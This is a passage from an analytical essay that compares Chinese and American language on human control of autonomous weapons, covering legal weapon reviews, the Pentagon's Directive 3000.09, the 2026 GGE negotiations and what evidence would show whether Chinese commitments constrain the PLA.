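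Outsiders do not know which office in China reviews a weapon, at what stage it does so, or whether it has ever stopped or restricted one. Mako adds that public documents give little sign of whether designers built abort functions, target discrimination or records for checking proportionality into armed drones from the start.

His most striking example is Atlas, a swarm system that the state-owned electronics group CETC demonstrated in March 2026. One operator directed up to 96 drones, using software that the company claims can distinguish targets, share out tasks and strike precisely. If each drone found one target, an operator who needed twenty seconds to judge each picture would take 32 minutes to judge them all. A competent legal review would have to take that time into account, and nobody outside China can tell whether any review did so.

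Mako concludes that China subordinates the law of armed conflict to rapid modernisation, but his evidence supports a weaker claim. He mostly shows that documents are hard to find, which would also be true if the PLA conducted careful reviews in secret. He concedes that the Party could, in theory, use its tight hold on the arms industry to impose one legal standard from research to production. He also says that the armed drones China has exported so far work mainly as remotely piloted aircraft, so people evidently still control most of what those drones do.

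### The English terms under the same questions

| Term | Binding text | Who does what, and when | Responsible person | Limit for the sake of those attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | No treaty in force | Detailed, but proposals differ | Yes, in most proposals | Yes |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | An internal Pentagon directive | Designers and approving officials have set tasks, but the level of judgement is open | Commanders and operators must follow the law of war | Through the law of war |
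| Human in the loop | A 2024 White House framework, for nuclear weapons | Agencies may not use AI to remove the person | The president decides | None stated |
| Control and human judgment | None: an agreed GGE report | In part, through a list of measures | In general terms | Through IHL |

Meaningful human control is the opposite of most of the Chinese terms in that it has plenty of content but no legal force of its own. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" in 2019 and tried to give it content by defining three functions. Control should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. By default, they would have a person choose the targets and would allow looser control only under exceptions that states had agreed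 on. If governments adopted that as a protocol, it would satisfy all four questions.

Halfway through the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states backed a binding instrument. Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* reports that the conference nevertheless ended without a mandate to negotiate one.

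The American formula does bind the Department of Defense's own people. Directive 3000.09 is an order to them, and a programme manager who ignores it can face consequences. But it is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally, and a foreigner whose house a drone destroys cannot invoke it in court. It also does not require a person in the loop. In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, goes further and writes that "the loop" exists nowhere in the department's policy, even though its officials use the phrase constantly.

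Some of those officials have made it sound like a rule. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against small drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", and the Pentagon stated in a press release that the rules of engagement still required a human in it. Three years later the department's chief AI officer doubted that this was possible for every autonomous decision. Rules of engagement are orders on when soldiers may fire. They bind a crew more directly than any directive, and armies keep most of them secret. An American officer may therefore have a strict duty that appears in no published policy, and so could a Chinese officer.

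DiNapoli uses a shipping accident to show how assigning responsibility can go wrong. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. Navy investigators blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer. Civilian investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or installed the system is known to have faced consequences. A term can therefore satisfy the third question on paper by naming the person nearest the controls, even though that person may have had the least power to prevent the harm.

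*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) complicates the fourth question by arguing that human control often gives only the appearance of safety or dignity. When testers find that operators wrongly distrust a targeting program, engineers change the display or the training until the operators agree with it more often. The operators still approve each target, but the engineers have worked hard to get that approval. Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and drawing a box and defining the targets inside it, as long as the information is equally good.

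Much depends on that condition. The officer who draws a square at 10:00 does not have the information that a drone's camera collects at 10:17, when a family has stopped beside the launcher. Even so, Davidovic is right that a person's approval does not in itself protect anyone. A flat rule against using the drones over towns might save more people than requiring an officer to approve every picture, and such a rule would contain none of the terms in either table.

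### China and the West, or armies and campaigners?

The end of the GGE's work in September 2026 fits badly with the contrast foreign writers often draw between Western commitment to human control and Chinese evasion of it. On 27 September Xinhua relayed a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards in a closed meeting on the last day. They took out requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

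Several of the deleted passages resembled provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The department was revising that directive and had not published the new version by late September. The United States was thus refusing to promise other countries some of what it already required of itself. Xinhua's story leaves out that China had also asked for looser wording earlier in the session.

On the wording of duties, China is closer to the United States than either is to the governments and campaigners that want a treaty. The countries that expect to field these weapons in large numbers prefer terms that leave the details to them. But soldiers are not all on one side. DiNapoli, a serving officer, wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control for AI in targeting and thinks it already applies that standard in a disjointed form, while Davidovic, a civilian philosopher, doubts the standard's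 value. Most of the 98 states that backed a binding instrument also have armies.

China and the United States still differ in what they publish. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09, see which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, and complain that a particular drone did not get their approval. An American major can publish an article calling the Defense Department's language confusing. China has no public counterpart to the directive, so outsiders can compare a Chinese weapon only with speeches, diplomatic papers and treaties. Publication alone does not show whether Chinese and American crews behave differently.

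### Two readings of Chinese usage

On the first reading, China uses the terms without accepting the obligations they imply. Kania connects China's diplomacy with "legal warfare" (法律战), which she describes as using law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding its constraints. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation told the UN General Assembly that the world needed a binding instrument to prevent "automated killing by machines". The next month the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous and able to carry out targeted strikes.

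Kania's case has become stronger since she made it. China defends "human control" as a general principle, but its delegates ask for looser wording whenever a draft begins to specify what an officer must do. Its proposed ban covers weapons that no army wants. Its clearest promise concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the leadership would never have delegated anyway. If the PLA treated human control as a duty in practice, one would expect some evidence of it after ten years of speeches, such as the name of a review office or a rule for drones that lose contact with their operators.

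The other reading is that China bases the duty on existing humanitarian law and each state's responsibility for its own forces, and uses "human control" as shorthand for the result. A Chinese perspective on AI weapons, published on the ICRC's law blog (2019), takes this approach. It starts from the duty to review such weapons under Additional Protocol I and insists that armies must always follow humanitarian law when using them. Several Chinese legal scholars who want limits on these weapons also base their proposals on review and accountability.

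This is a respectable legal position. Article 57 already identifies who must take precautions and when. The treaty containing it binds China, and the United States has not ratified it. A new phrase could even do harm if officers came to think that pressing an approval button satisfied the law. The position also fits China's objection in Geneva to a single list of limits for every battle.

Its weak point is national responsibility. When a government relies on its own reviews and discipline instead of an international rule, other states have to trust those reviews and that discipline, and China has disclosed very little about either. China also told the GGE that legal obligations are internal affairs with no uniform standard, which is hard to reconcile with relying entirely on a common body of law. It is also unclear how existing law would deal with a weapon that nobody can recall, and China's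 own requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon would add something there.

Both readings imply that the Chinese terms themselves add little. They differ on whether humanitarian law, as the PLA applies it, constrains the officer when she launches her drones. More quotations from diplomats will not settle that question. The first reading better explains what China asked for in September 2026, and the second better explains where a duty could come from.

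### Evidence that would separate them

Published review rules would help most if they showed that lawyers see a weapon early enough to change it and have the power to reject it. A procedure that begins after the factory has delivered the drones would favour the first reading. A case in which a review delayed a Chinese weapon or restricted its use would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the law had constrained the PLA.

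Rules on release authority, the power to permit a weapon to fire, would be just as informative. For a system like Atlas, it would be enough to know the rank of the person who can permit strikes, whether that permission covers one target or an area, and how long it lasts. An order that requires approval for each target near civilians, and makes the drones break off when jamming cuts the link, would be strong evidence for the second reading, while one that lets a captain approve strikes across a whole district until the batteries run out would be strong evidence against it. The PLA could publish a summary of these rules without revealing much to an enemy, as the Pentagon does with its approval process.

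Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a treaty that might make such disclosure routine by requiring states to tell one another which weapons they intend to use with less than the default level of human control, and which exception they rely on. Meanwhile, the other parties to Additional Protocol I can still ask China about its review procedures, though a refusal would prove little because few countries answer such questions.

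Outsiders may be able to get some evidence without Beijing's help. By Mako's count, China has supplied armed drones to dozens of countries, and the buyers have the manuals and can see which actions the operator must confirm. Export models may differ from those the PLA keeps, and the manuals do not reveal Chinese commanders' orders. But if the models sold abroad require a person to approve each strike and have a working abort command, it becomes harder to argue that Chinese designers treat human control as merely diplomatic language.
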